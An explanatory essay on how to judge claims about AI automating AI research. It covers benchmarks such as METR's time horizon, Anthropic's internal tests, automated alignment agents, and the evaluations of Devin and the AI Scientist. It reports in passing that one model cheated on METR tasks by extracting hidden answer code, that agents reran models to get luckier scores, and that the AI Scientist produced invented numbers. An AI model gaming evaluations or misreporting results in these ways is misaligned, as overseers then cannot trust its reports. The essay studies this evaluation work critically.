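# Capability, adoption and impact in claims about AI research automation

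## What do capability, adoption and impact mean in claims about AI research?

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to build new AI systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the leading AI companies, all pursue it openly. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) explains that it could bring forward both the benefits of AI and its dangerous uses, and could leave fewer people able to oversee the work.

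The sentence "AI is automating AI research" can mean that an AI system is able to do research work (capability), that researchers are using it for their work (adoption), or that research goes faster or better because of it (impact). These claims need different evidence, and any one of them can be true while another is false.

### What AI research consists of

AI research and development (AI R&D) is all the work that goes into making a new model. Chan and colleagues divide it into four activities: generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing code and collecting data), running the experiments, and analysing the results. Running an experiment can be as simple as starting a program, but at large scale it means spreading the work over many machines and watching for failures. *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Claude's developer, Anthropic, divides AI R&D into engineering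 (writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting them and choosing what to try next).

All of this needs computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's R&D computing in 2024 went to experiments and only about 10% to the final training runs that produce released models. So a researcher with a good idea and finished code may still have to wait for chips.

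### The three kinds of claim

A capability claim describes what an AI system can do under stated conditions, whether or not anyone uses it that way. An example is "Given two hours and the program's own tests, the model can find and fix this bug." *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) makes the broader claim that the best systems now complete AI R&D tasks that take human experts hours to days.

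An adoption claim is about how much people use AI, or what share of some work passes through it. "Engineers at this laboratory hand 60% of their bug reports to the model" is an adoption claim. So is Anthropic's statement that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase. An adoption claim needs a denominator, because AI's share of the code can differ from its share of the tasks, hours or decisions. *Atria Dawn* (2026), written by the developers of the model of the same name, reports that 713 of 739 R&D tasks (96.5%) involved AI, but "involved" could mean anything from asking the AI one question to having it do the whole task.

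Some adoption claims concern how independently the AI works. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on another model, rates AI on a five-level scale across the tasks involved in developing that model. It warns that the levels "describe autonomy rather than productivity gains or output quality".

An impact claim is a claim about the difference AI makes compared with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without AI. For example, "This project took nine weeks and would have taken ten without the model" is an impact claim. Every impact claim relies on a counterfactual, even when the speaker doesn't state it.

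The counterfactual also makes impact hard to measure, because a project happens only once and nobody can observe how it would have gone without AI. Researchers have to estimate this, either by randomly assigning tasks to people with and without AI or by asking the people who did the work. *Atria Dawn* uses the second, easier method. Participants estimated how long their own part of each task would have taken without AI, holding scope, quality and other resources fixed. They could also mark a task as infeasible without AI, in which case "time saved" has no obvious meaning. Impact can also be negative. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) defines an AI system's usefulness as a counterfactual change in what a person can achieve, and allows for cases where people rely on the system too much and end up worse off.

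Impact claims also differ in scope. Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI raises one researcher's output in a given time. The overall R&D speed-up is the factor by which AI raises the pace of a whole laboratory's progress. That pace depends on computing power as well as people, so the two factors need not be equal.

### Which claims support which

AI's work can have an impact only if somebody uses the AI, and that use can succeed only if the AI is able to do the task. Good evidence of this kind of impact is therefore also evidence of adoption and of some capability.

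AI can change a laboratory's research without doing any of it. For example, a laboratory might stop hiring junior engineers because it expects a better model next year. Heavy use is also weak evidence of capability until someone checks the results, since staff might use a tool that keeps failing them if a manager counts how often they open it.

A system's capability leads to adoption only if the system is also reliable enough and cheap enough for people to want it. An average score doesn't show how reliable a system is. A model that succeeds on 80% of tasks may always fail on the same recognisable fifth, which staff can learn to avoid, or it may fail unpredictably, so that staff have to check everything. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a proposal by Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and coauthors to measure reliability separately from accuracy because reliability has lagged. Cunningham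 and colleagues define R&D as "automatable" once AI can make improvements as good as those of human researchers at equal cost, but they warn that even automatable work may stay with humans because of slow uptake or regulation.

There is some evidence of such a gap in the wider economy. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) compared how much people use AI for occupational tasks with how often an AI agent could complete test scenarios built from such tasks, and found that use lagged behind capability. The comparison is rough, because the usage figures come from an older collection of chatbot conversations and some of the agents' tools were simulated. It is also not direct evidence about AI laboratories, where staff presumably adopt new models sooner than most people.

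Adoption is evidence of impact only if the use succeeds, the work would have gone more slowly without it, and no other step holds the project back. *Intelligence Impact Quotient (IIQ)* (2026) cites a study by Humlum and Vestergaard in which workers adopted chatbots rapidly and reported benefits, but wages and recorded hours barely changed in the short run. Wages and hours don't measure research output, so the study is a reason for caution about inferring impact from adoption, not an estimate for AI research. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI in organisations, gives some reasons the gains may not appear, including users' skill, the time they need to learn the tools and their incentives at work.

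A bottleneck is the step that limits the pace of the whole process once other steps have become faster. Cunningham and colleagues list several possible bottlenecks in AI research: human labour (if agents help with only some parts of the work), data, and chips for experiments, for training or for running the agents. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the maximum speedup of a whole job based on the share of the job that isn't sped up.

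Neither the companies nor the researchers dispute the gap between capability and impact. Chan and colleagues treat test results as leading indicators but say it is unclear how directly they translate into productivity. Anthropic acknowledges that public benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do, "can't reveal the impact" on AI development, and uses its internal data for that instead.

### An invented laboratory

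In this invented example, a laboratory sorts its work into 20 types of task. Its newest model passes tests on 16 of them, or 80%, and staff regularly use the model on nine, or 45%.

Staff may also have good reason not to use the model on the other seven tasks, which it passes. One of these is a kind of data check that takes a person two hours. The model can attempt it at almost no expense, but verifying the answer takes a person an hour and a half, and three times in ten the answer is wrong and the person has to do the check anyway. The expected time with the model is 1.5 + 0.3 × 2 = 2.1 hours, so the staff sensibly keep doing the check themselves, even though the model's test score of 70% is genuine.

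The nine types they do use the model for are all engineering, and used to take 20 days of a typical 100-day project. With the model, that work takes eight days, plus four days of checking.

| Part of the project | Days without the model | Days with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for and running experiments | 45 | 45 |
| Choosing what to try, interpreting results | 25 | 25 |
| Engineering without the model | 10 | 10 |
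| Engineering on the nine task types | 20 | 8 |
| Checking the model's work | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 92 |

Three newspapers could now run three headlines:

- "AI passes tests on 80% of research task types"
- "Laboratory still does most kinds of research task without AI"
- "AI shortens research projects by just 8%"

All three are true. A reader who took them as answers to one question would conclude that somebody was lying.

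The laboratory can also get its own impact wrong by comparing this year with last year. Suppose a project took 110 days last year, before the laboratory had the model, and takes 92 days now, a fall of about 16%. The laboratory has also bought more chips since then, which cut the waiting by ten days. Without the model, a project would now take 100 days, so the model accounts for eight of the 18 days saved and the chips for the rest.

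Shortening each project by 8% lets the laboratory get more research done only if it has chips to spare. In that case, it could complete about 9% more projects in a year (100 divided by 92). If the chips already run day and night, each project finishes sooner, but the laboratory completes no more of them in a year because every project still needs the same amount of chip time.

### A shift of sense and an honest inference

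"The model passes tests on 80% of task types, so AI now does 80% of our research" uses the same number for two different things. The first 80% measures capability, as a share of task types, while the second measures adoption, as a share of the total work. A more careful argument would be "The model passes tests on 80% of task types. For most of these we can check its answers in minutes, so we expect to be using it on most of them within a year." This prediction may also be wrong, but it states the premise it depends on, so somebody who knows how long the checking takes can object to it.

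It is reasonable to argue from capability to impact, provided the connecting premise is stated. People have to make this kind of argument whenever they look ahead, and a strong capability result should usually raise one's estimate of future impact somewhat. Cunningham and colleagues give an old example in which the premise was left out. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". They point out that this conclusion also requires that new improvements do not become too hard to find and that no bottleneck breaks the loop. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* handles a similar step better. It argues that AI R&D may well be automated before most other work, and it gives four reasons: the work is mostly digital, it has many clear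 measures of success, automating it promises a competitive edge, and the companies know their own workflows. A reader who thinks that choosing research directions has no clear measure of success can therefore dispute the second reason specifically.

Critics can make the same mistake in reverse by inferring a lack of capability from a small impact. They might say, "Projects are only 8% shorter, so the model can't really do research." In the invented laboratory, the impact is small mostly because projects have to wait for chips and because people do some of the work without the model.

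### Older versions of the distinction

Economists had this argument about computers. In *We'd Better Watch Out*, Robert Solow (1987) reviewed a book on American manufacturing whose authors believed that programmable automation had brought a revolution. They said they did not need to show a break in productivity growth, since that would depend on how effectively people used the technology. Solow called this a cop-out and made the remark now known as the Solow paradox: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Triplett (1999), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, went through the common explanations, one of which is that computers had not been widely adopted in an economic sense, because they made up a small share of the capital stock. According to a reader's comment on the Stand-Up Economist blog, Solow told the New York Times in 2000 that computers now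 did show up in the statistics. The lack of measured impact in 1987 had been a poor guide to computers' later impact.

Narayanan and Kapoor brought the distinction to AI in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", which separates invention, innovation and diffusion. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review each other's work, illustrates the stages: building the next language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. In a slide deck also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan matches measures to stages, using benchmarks for models, uplift studies for products, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for the last stage, when organisations adapt. In his example, whose figures are no longer current, 40% of American adults used generative AI but for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours, which he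 converts into a productivity gain of 0.125–0.875 percentage points. Both ends of that range are a quarter of the share of hours, so the impact figure seems to be an adoption figure multiplied by an assumed 25% gain, and its accuracy depends on that assumption.

The two authors also use their scheme to forecast that AI will transform society over decades, even if capabilities advance rapidly. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they therefore called it strange that interest in their essay rose after the disappointing launch of OpenAI's GPT-5. One can accept the distinction without accepting the forecast. The critical essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that impacts may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI a technology like the others. And a laboratory that builds a model can start using it the same day, without having to persuade another organization to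 adopt it, so the stages may follow each other much faster in AI research than in the rest of the economy.

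## What do benchmarks and research demonstrations show?

The evidence that AI can do AI research comes from benchmarks and from demonstrations in which AI agents (models that run programs and work through many steps by themselves) carry out a research project. Some results are very strong. For example, CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, and Anthropic reports that models' scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly perfect fifteen months later. Reproducing a paper is a useful research skill, but it doesn't require a model to come up with the idea or find a new result.

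### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure is the time horizon, from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it to describe models' abilities in human terms. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

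Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the calculation. METR runs each model about eight times on every task and times human experts on the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. If a task takes a human t minutes, the model's chance of success is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b log₂ t)),

where a and b are the numbers that best fit the model's results. The 50% horizon is then 2^(a/b) minutes. The 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 2^(1.39/b). With b = 0.6, a value chosen only for illustration, that factor is about five, so a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 2.4 hours.

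A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person about 12 hours, and the model may finish them in far less time. The model may still fail at some shorter tasks, because the curve averages over easy and hard cases of the same length.

Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the values up to Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic gives METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview:

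| Model | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes |
| o1 (December 2024) | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | at least 16 hours |

The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Anthropic now puts the doubling time at roughly four months.

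On its tracker page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it had too few hard tasks at the time. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes, and Opus 4.6 could already solve some of the hardest ones in the suite. Lee reports that METR's confidence interval for that model ran from 5 to 66 hours, a range of nearly four doublings, or about 15 months of progress at the faster rate.

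The human times are uncertain too. METR had treated each task's average human time as exact, although some averages came from only a few attempts and some tasks had no successful human attempt. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, included this uncertainty in its estimates. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, which makes sense because an error that stretches all the human times equally leaves the ratio between two models' horizons unchanged. But if METR used stronger people on the harder tasks, the error would differ between tasks, and the reanalysis could not test for that.

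Cheating also makes benchmark results harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had run in the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR counted such runs. A company using an AI agent for real work would care more about the model's tendency to cheat than about its measured horizon.

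The rise from 30 seconds to many hours on the same kind of task in METR's benchmark is a large gain in capability, even if every figure is off by a factor of two or three. Witkin therefore goes too far in *Against the METR graph* when he argues, from the artificial tasks and the small, unrepresentative sample of human testers, that it is hard to draw substantive conclusions from the benchmark. His objection is much stronger against people who read "12 hours" as "a day and a half of an engineer's job".

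*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. The new suite's tasks are much longer and more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. For instance, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. The new tasks partly solve the problem of measuring long horizons, but the results make it harder to describe a model's research ability with a single number.

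METR has also used capability tests to help assess impact. Before the release of Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) asked whether the model would "dramatically" accelerate AI R&D at Anthropic. Its evidence included five sets of test tasks, one of them a budget-limited version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Tests like these can help rule out a dramatic acceleration, because a model that fails at most research tasks probably can't transform a laboratory by doing its research. Passing them is weaker evidence that a model will do so, for the reasons that made the invented laboratory's projects only 8% shorter. METR later studied the acceleration inside Anthropic more directly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

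### From a 3x to a 52x speed-up

Anthropic runs the same test every time it releases a model. Claude receives a program that trains a small AI model and has to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 reached an average speed-up of about 3x. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

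According to a footnote in the essay, the 52x "should not be read as a real-world training speedup", because the result depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Suppose the original code takes 104 minutes. A 4x speed-up cuts this to 26 minutes and a 52x speed-up to two minutes. If Anthropic had started the test from the human's 26-minute version, the same two-minute program would have counted as a 13x speed-up. Experts have presumably already put plenty of work into the code for a laboratory's largest training runs, so there may be much less left to gain.

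Anthropic therefore recommends comparing models with each other and with the human on this one task. In that comparison the result is impressive, and the company's word "superhuman" seems fair for this narrow kind of work. But the human figure is the time needed to reach 4x, and it doesn't show how far a person would get in a month. The test also depends on correctness checks written in advance, which let the model discard a bad change within minutes. Engineers who want to speed up an unfamiliar system may first have to work out what "correct" means for it.

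### Choosing the next step

Another Anthropic test concerns judgment. The company took real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers were using Claude to investigate an open question, such as why a training run kept crashing. It looked for moments when the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction and found 129. It showed various Claude models the work up to each of these points and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the human had the better idea.

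Claude Opus 4.5 beat the human choice 51% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview 64% of the time, a difference of about 17 of the 129 moments. Anthropic picked moments when the human had chosen badly, so it says this is not a like-for-like comparison between model and human. As a check, it ran the same test on 127 moments when the human's next move was strong, and the judge preferred the model's suggestion about 20% of the time.

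Neither percentage says how often the model would beat a researcher over a whole working day, because that depends on how often researchers go astray. If one moment in ten is a detour and the rest resemble the 127 strong ones, the model's suggestion would win 0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 20%, or about 24% of the time. For the model to win more than half the time, about 68% of all moments would have to be detours. (This is rough, since many ordinary moments probably belong in neither set, and a suggestion that fails to beat a strong human move may still be just as good.)

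A model that loses most comparisons could still be a valuable adviser if it wins when the researcher is stuck. But the researchers in these sessions presumably didn't know they were taking a detour. To benefit from the 64%, they would need to tell the good advice from the bad without knowing how things turned out, as the judge did. The test also scored suggestions without anyone carrying them out.

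The improvement from 51% to 64% is better evidence, because both models were tested on the same moments. Anthropic calls it "an early signal" that models are getting better at research judgment, which seems about right. The test doesn't show that Claude makes better research decisions than Anthropic's scientists, but it would also be wrong to dismiss it as rigged and uninformative.

### Agents on a whole project

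In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which agents did more than take the next step. The question was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one, which matters for AI safety because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The project had a natural scale. The floor was how well the weak supervisor did on its own, and the ceiling was how well the strong model did after training on correct answers. A method's score was the share of this gap that it recovered:

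(method's result − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The Claude agents, which proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with one another, recovered 97%. The agents worked a combined 800 hours, and the computing cost about $18,000, or about $22 per agent-hour. If the two humans each worked a 40-hour week, the agents had about ten times as many hours. That difference matters when comparing skill, but perhaps less to a laboratory, which would willingly pay $18,000 to solve an important problem.

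The agents' result "didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models", which are the models a laboratory would want the method for. Humans also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, but the agents designed every experiment themselves. The project is therefore good evidence that they can search for methods when they have a reliable score to aim at, and weaker evidence that the methods they find will be useful elsewhere.

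Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this second point more carefully. They studied ten ways a model can misbehave, such as lying under pressure or caving to a user's mistaken belief. For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks, and the agent tried again.

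The scoring made it hard for a method to score well while neglecting one of the benchmarks. For each benchmark, the program calculated what fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed, then took the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closed 40% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 27% but a geometric mean of zero. The researchers also hid one benchmark from the agents. On that benchmark, the agents' top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures, and the gains persisted on models up to 4.7 times larger.

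As a human baseline, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to write down an idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans never saw a result and so could not revise their ideas. First attempts often fail, and the agents were judged on their best method rather than their first. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities.

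The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods, and the best of many noisy scores is partly luck. If all 150 methods had been equally good, the top score would still have been about 2.6 standard deviations above the true value. Some agents exploited this. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating, and 26 of those reran the same model in the hope of a luckier score. The hidden benchmark removes much of the doubt about whether the methods work at all, but it doesn't establish how far ahead of the humans they were.

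The most realistic part of the study used Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 solutions and raised the model's score on an automated behaviour audit to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, which went through the full training, scores 72%. The task is close to a real step in AI development, but the agent was optimizing for the same audit that produced the 65%, and the audit covers only the ten failures. Anthropic's own training also has to address problems that nobody has yet built a test for.

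### Two papers that their authors rejected

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used human graders instead of an automatic score. They gave an agent the central question of a research paper that was not yet public, then asked researchers who wrote the paper to grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

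They did this for two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the "personas" that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resembles what it should expect. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its running costs, and a separate budget for experiments. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper got a 2 and the other paper got a 1, both clear rejections.

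The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and they needed technical help with only one bug, which was in the surrounding software. Nine of the eleven collaborators, who study AI agents, had wrongly predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

The research went wrong early. Both agents began with sensible hypotheses, similar to the original authors' first ideas, but dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. In the personas project, the agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When automated reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again. They never got an acceptance in about fifteen rounds of self-review, yet they finished with more than half of the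 $3,000 unspent. Viet Nguyen, one of the graders, objected that the agent had concluded from a few failed attempts that no method of that kind could work.

A rerun of the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own agent software, had similar problems, although this agent found a suitable real-world dataset. It made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days.

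Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew an AI had written the submissions and had their own preferred answers to the questions. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which could have influenced the design and interpretation. They also could not test what was then Anthropic's strongest model, and stronger models have come out since. I would give the result more weight only because the agents' own reviewers, which had no such opinions, didn't accept the papers either.

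The study is also a test of complete delegation. A researcher who checked the personas project after five hours might have told the agent to return to its other hypotheses, and the agent's engineering could then have saved weeks. The two rejections are therefore little evidence of how much faster a person works with such an agent.

Anthropic and Kirgis and colleagues use the word "open-ended" differently. Anthropic calls its weak-supervision project open-ended because the agents chose their own methods, but Kirgis and colleagues class it as automatically verifiable because a program could score the outcome. How much such agents could speed up a laboratory depends on which kind of work produces most of its progress. Anthropic argues that great new ideas arrive years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, agents that are good at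 improving a score could matter a great deal even with poor research taste. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research.

### How a test differs from daily research

In most of these tests, someone had already set the goal. Even the shadow evaluations began with a question that experienced researchers had thought worth months of their time. Lee points out that at work, it may be unclear what needs doing, and the goal may change along the way. Anthropic reports that Claude still has large gaps in choosing goals, so the tests tend to leave out the part of the job where the company sees Claude as weakest.

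An automatic score makes a test objective and cheap to run, but it also changes the task. Witkin quotes METR acknowledging that automatic scoring tends to make tasks less open-ended and reduce the need for value judgments. Automatic scoring also helps the agent. Chen and colleagues' agents could try about 150 methods because each one trained in half an hour and then received a score. An experiment that takes three weeks and ends in an ambiguous graph doesn't allow that kind of search. Newsroom America notes that developers can most easily train models by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) where a computer can check the answer, which is another reason to expect performance on benchmarks to exceed performance on other work.

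The choice of cases can favour either side. Anthropic's 129 detours made the human choices look weak, while its 127 strong moves made them look good. Kirgis and colleagues chose two questions at the level of a top conference, which is harder than much of a laboratory's ordinary work. Developers can also select results after the work is done. Because generating a paper with AI is cheap, they can submit many and announce only the one that reviewers accept.

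Benchmarks also leave out the effort of human checking, which is why staff at the invented laboratory kept doing their data check themselves. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, work that agents appear to have completed at OpenAI can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded unaided on 46% of those two-to-four-hour tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam contrasts this figure with the much longer time horizons on METR's chart.

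Checking open-ended research can take a lot of expert time. Kirgis and colleagues say they could study only two papers because grading in depth required experts on the question and days of review. A laboratory whose agents produced a hundred such papers a week could not read them all with that care. Even careful reading may not be enough. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that some alignment research is so hard to supervise that humans and agents could both miss the same systematic errors, and a laboratory could become confident in a wrong result.

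## What does it mean to call a system an AI engineer or a research intern?

A company that calls its product an "AI engineer" or a "research intern" can tell the public a lot in a few words, because most people know roughly what an engineer does and few read benchmark tables. But a job title combines claims about capability, adoption and impact. People who hear that a neighbour is an engineer assume that she can do engineering, that somebody employs her to do it, and that her work is worth at least her salary.

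A person with the job title "engineer" can usually do the work, is employed to do it, and produces something useful, because employers don't pay for useless work for long. But a company can give its AI system the same title before anyone has used it for that job, and the company choosing the title is also selling the system.

A job also consists of many tasks, and employers test only a few of them. An interviewer who watches a candidate solve a programming puzzle assumes that the same person can read a colleague's code, ask what the customer meant and notice when a request is impossible. Because these skills tend to come together in people, the assumption is reasonable for a human candidate. It is much less reliable for an AI system, which may solve the puzzle better than the interviewer but fail to notice that a request is impossible and spend a day working on it.

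### Devin, the "first AI software engineer"

The startup Cognition launched Devin, an agent with its own code editor, command line and web browser, on 12 March 2024. Wu (2024), in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, described it as a "tireless, skilled teammate" and invited readers to "Hire Devin", though at that point they could only join a waiting list. He showed Devin fixing bugs, setting up fine-tuning for a language model when given only a link to a research repository, and completing a paid job from the freelance site Upwork. According to The Daily Star's *Meet Devin, the AI software engineer*, Cognition also claimed that Devin had passed practical engineering interviews at leading AI companies.

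The measured evidence was a score on SWE-bench, a collection of 2,294 real problems from open-source Python projects. The agent gets a description of the problem and the project's code, and succeeds if its changes pass the project's tests. Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) reports that Devin tried a random quarter of the problems, with 45 minutes for each, and solved 79 of 570, or 13.86%. The best earlier results were 4.80% for a model told which files to edit and 1.96% for one that was not.

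This was a big advance on a hard benchmark. Cognition admitted that neither earlier figure was strictly comparable, and The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that the comparison left out newer models such as Claude 3. Still, Devin failed to fix about six bugs out of every seven. A human engineer with that record would have an awkward meeting with the manager. (No engineer would have scored 100% either. Cognition found a problem whose test requires the exact wording of an error message that the description never mentions.)

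Early users took up the language of employment too. Every's *Coding With Devin* (2024) opens with the "onboarding" of new engineers, and its subtitle is "Is it an employee or a tool?"

Detailed reports from outside the company came about nine months later. The team at Answer.AI, which routinely tries out AI tools for developers, gave Devin 20 tasks from its own work over a month. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025) reports three successes, 14 failures and three inconclusive results. The first tasks went well. In one, Devin moved data from a Notion database into a Google spreadsheet in about an hour, with only a few minutes of human attention. But it succeeded at none of the nine tasks that involved analysing or changing existing code, which most engineers spend much of their time on.

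Some of the failures wasted a lot of time. Devin spent more than a day trying to set up several applications in a way that the hosting service doesn't support, and invented features that the service doesn't have. One team member worked through Devin's attempts at a new feature for several hours, gave up, and wrote it alone in about 90 minutes, so Devin's impact on that task was clearly negative. The team also couldn't find a pattern that predicted which tasks Devin would succeed at, so they couldn't give it only those tasks.

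*Testing Devin* (tuliren, 2024), by an engineer at the AI company Liquid AI, describes a similar experience. Devin completed only the simplest of ten tasks and part of another, at a cost of $212.

Together, the two trials had four full successes in 30 tasks, or 13%, almost the same as the 13.86% benchmark score from the launch. The match is partly luck, since the tasks were different and Cognition had presumably changed Devin in the meantime. But a buyer who ignored the title and looked only at the benchmark score would have had about the right expectations.

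Liquid AI kept paying for Devin anyway. In *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025), the same engineer said he had learned to expect Devin to finish only 30–50% of a piece of work, and to split large functions into smaller ones that are easier to test. The company had adopted Devin because it was useful for part of an engineer's job, even though it couldn't do the whole job.

Devin has improved a great deal since then. Cognition reported in *Devin's 2025 Performance Review* (2025) that customers accepted 67% of the code changes Devin proposed, up from 34% a year earlier, and had merged hundreds of thousands of changes. Some of the increase may come from customers learning what to ask for, as tuliren did. Cognition also gave examples of large time savings. At one bank, Devin converted each file of an old system in three to four hours, compared with 30 to 40 for human engineers. Cognition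 chose these examples itself, and they show the best cases rather than the average one.

Cognition was more candid about the title in its review than at the launch. It found Devin hard to place on the kind of scale companies use to grade engineers, because human engineers tend to be at about the same level in everything, while Devin was "senior-level at codebase understanding but junior at execution". Devin did best on tasks with clear requirements and checkable results that would take a junior engineer four to eight hours. It couldn't take an ambiguous project from start to finish, and it usually did worse if the user changed the requirements halfway through.

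Cognition also cites a finding that engineers spend only 20% of their time writing code. Calling an agent an "engineer" obscures how much of the job it would take over. An agent that wrote all the code would take over about a fifth of an engineer's hours, plus whatever it could do to help with planning, reviewing and documentation.

### Sakana's "AI Scientist"

Five months after Devin's launch, the Tokyo startup Sakana AI and researchers from Oxford and the University of British Columbia (UBC) gave their system a grander title. *The AI Scientist* (2024), published on 12 August, presented it as the first comprehensive framework for fully automatic scientific discovery.

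The user gives the system a template, a small working experiment in machine learning. A language model proposes changes to the experiment and searches a database of papers to check whether the ideas are new. The system then edits the code, runs it, plots the results and writes a paper. Finally, an automated reviewer grades the paper.

Sakana AI claimed that its system "automates the entire research lifecycle" for about $15 a paper, and called it the beginning of a new era in scientific discovery. It also said that the system could produce papers worth a "Weak Accept" at a top machine learning conference, as judged by its own automated reviewer. On the same page, Sakana AI admitted that the system sometimes implemented its ideas incorrectly, made unfair comparisons and had trouble telling which of two numbers was larger.

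The first systematic independent test of Sakana's AI Scientist came in February 2025. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, asked the system to find ways to make recommendation algorithms use less energy. They had to write the template themselves, which took about 15 hours, and supply two starting ideas, although they had expected only to type in a request.

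The system added ten ideas and rated all twelve as new, although several were well known, including a standard technique for training in small batches. Coding errors stopped five of the twelve experiments. The other seven became papers, four of which contained wrong or invented numbers. Structural problems were also common, and one paper still had the placeholder "Conclusions Here".

One failure by the AI Scientist shows why a finished paper is weak evidence of research ability. The experiment tested a way to evaluate a model with less computation, by splitting the data into fewer parts. This method can save energy but can't produce better results than the standard method. The system was supposed to try two, three, four and five parts, but by mistake it always used two. It also never reran the standard method for comparison, and the results seemed to show that the method with fewer parts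 was better. A competent researcher would have seen that this was impossible and looked for the bug, but the AI Scientist wrote up the result.

Its automated reviewer recommended rejecting all seven papers but missed the most serious errors. It also recommended rejecting nine of ten papers by humans, although conference reviewers had accepted five of the ten. A "Weak Accept" from this reviewer is therefore poor evidence that a conference would take the paper.

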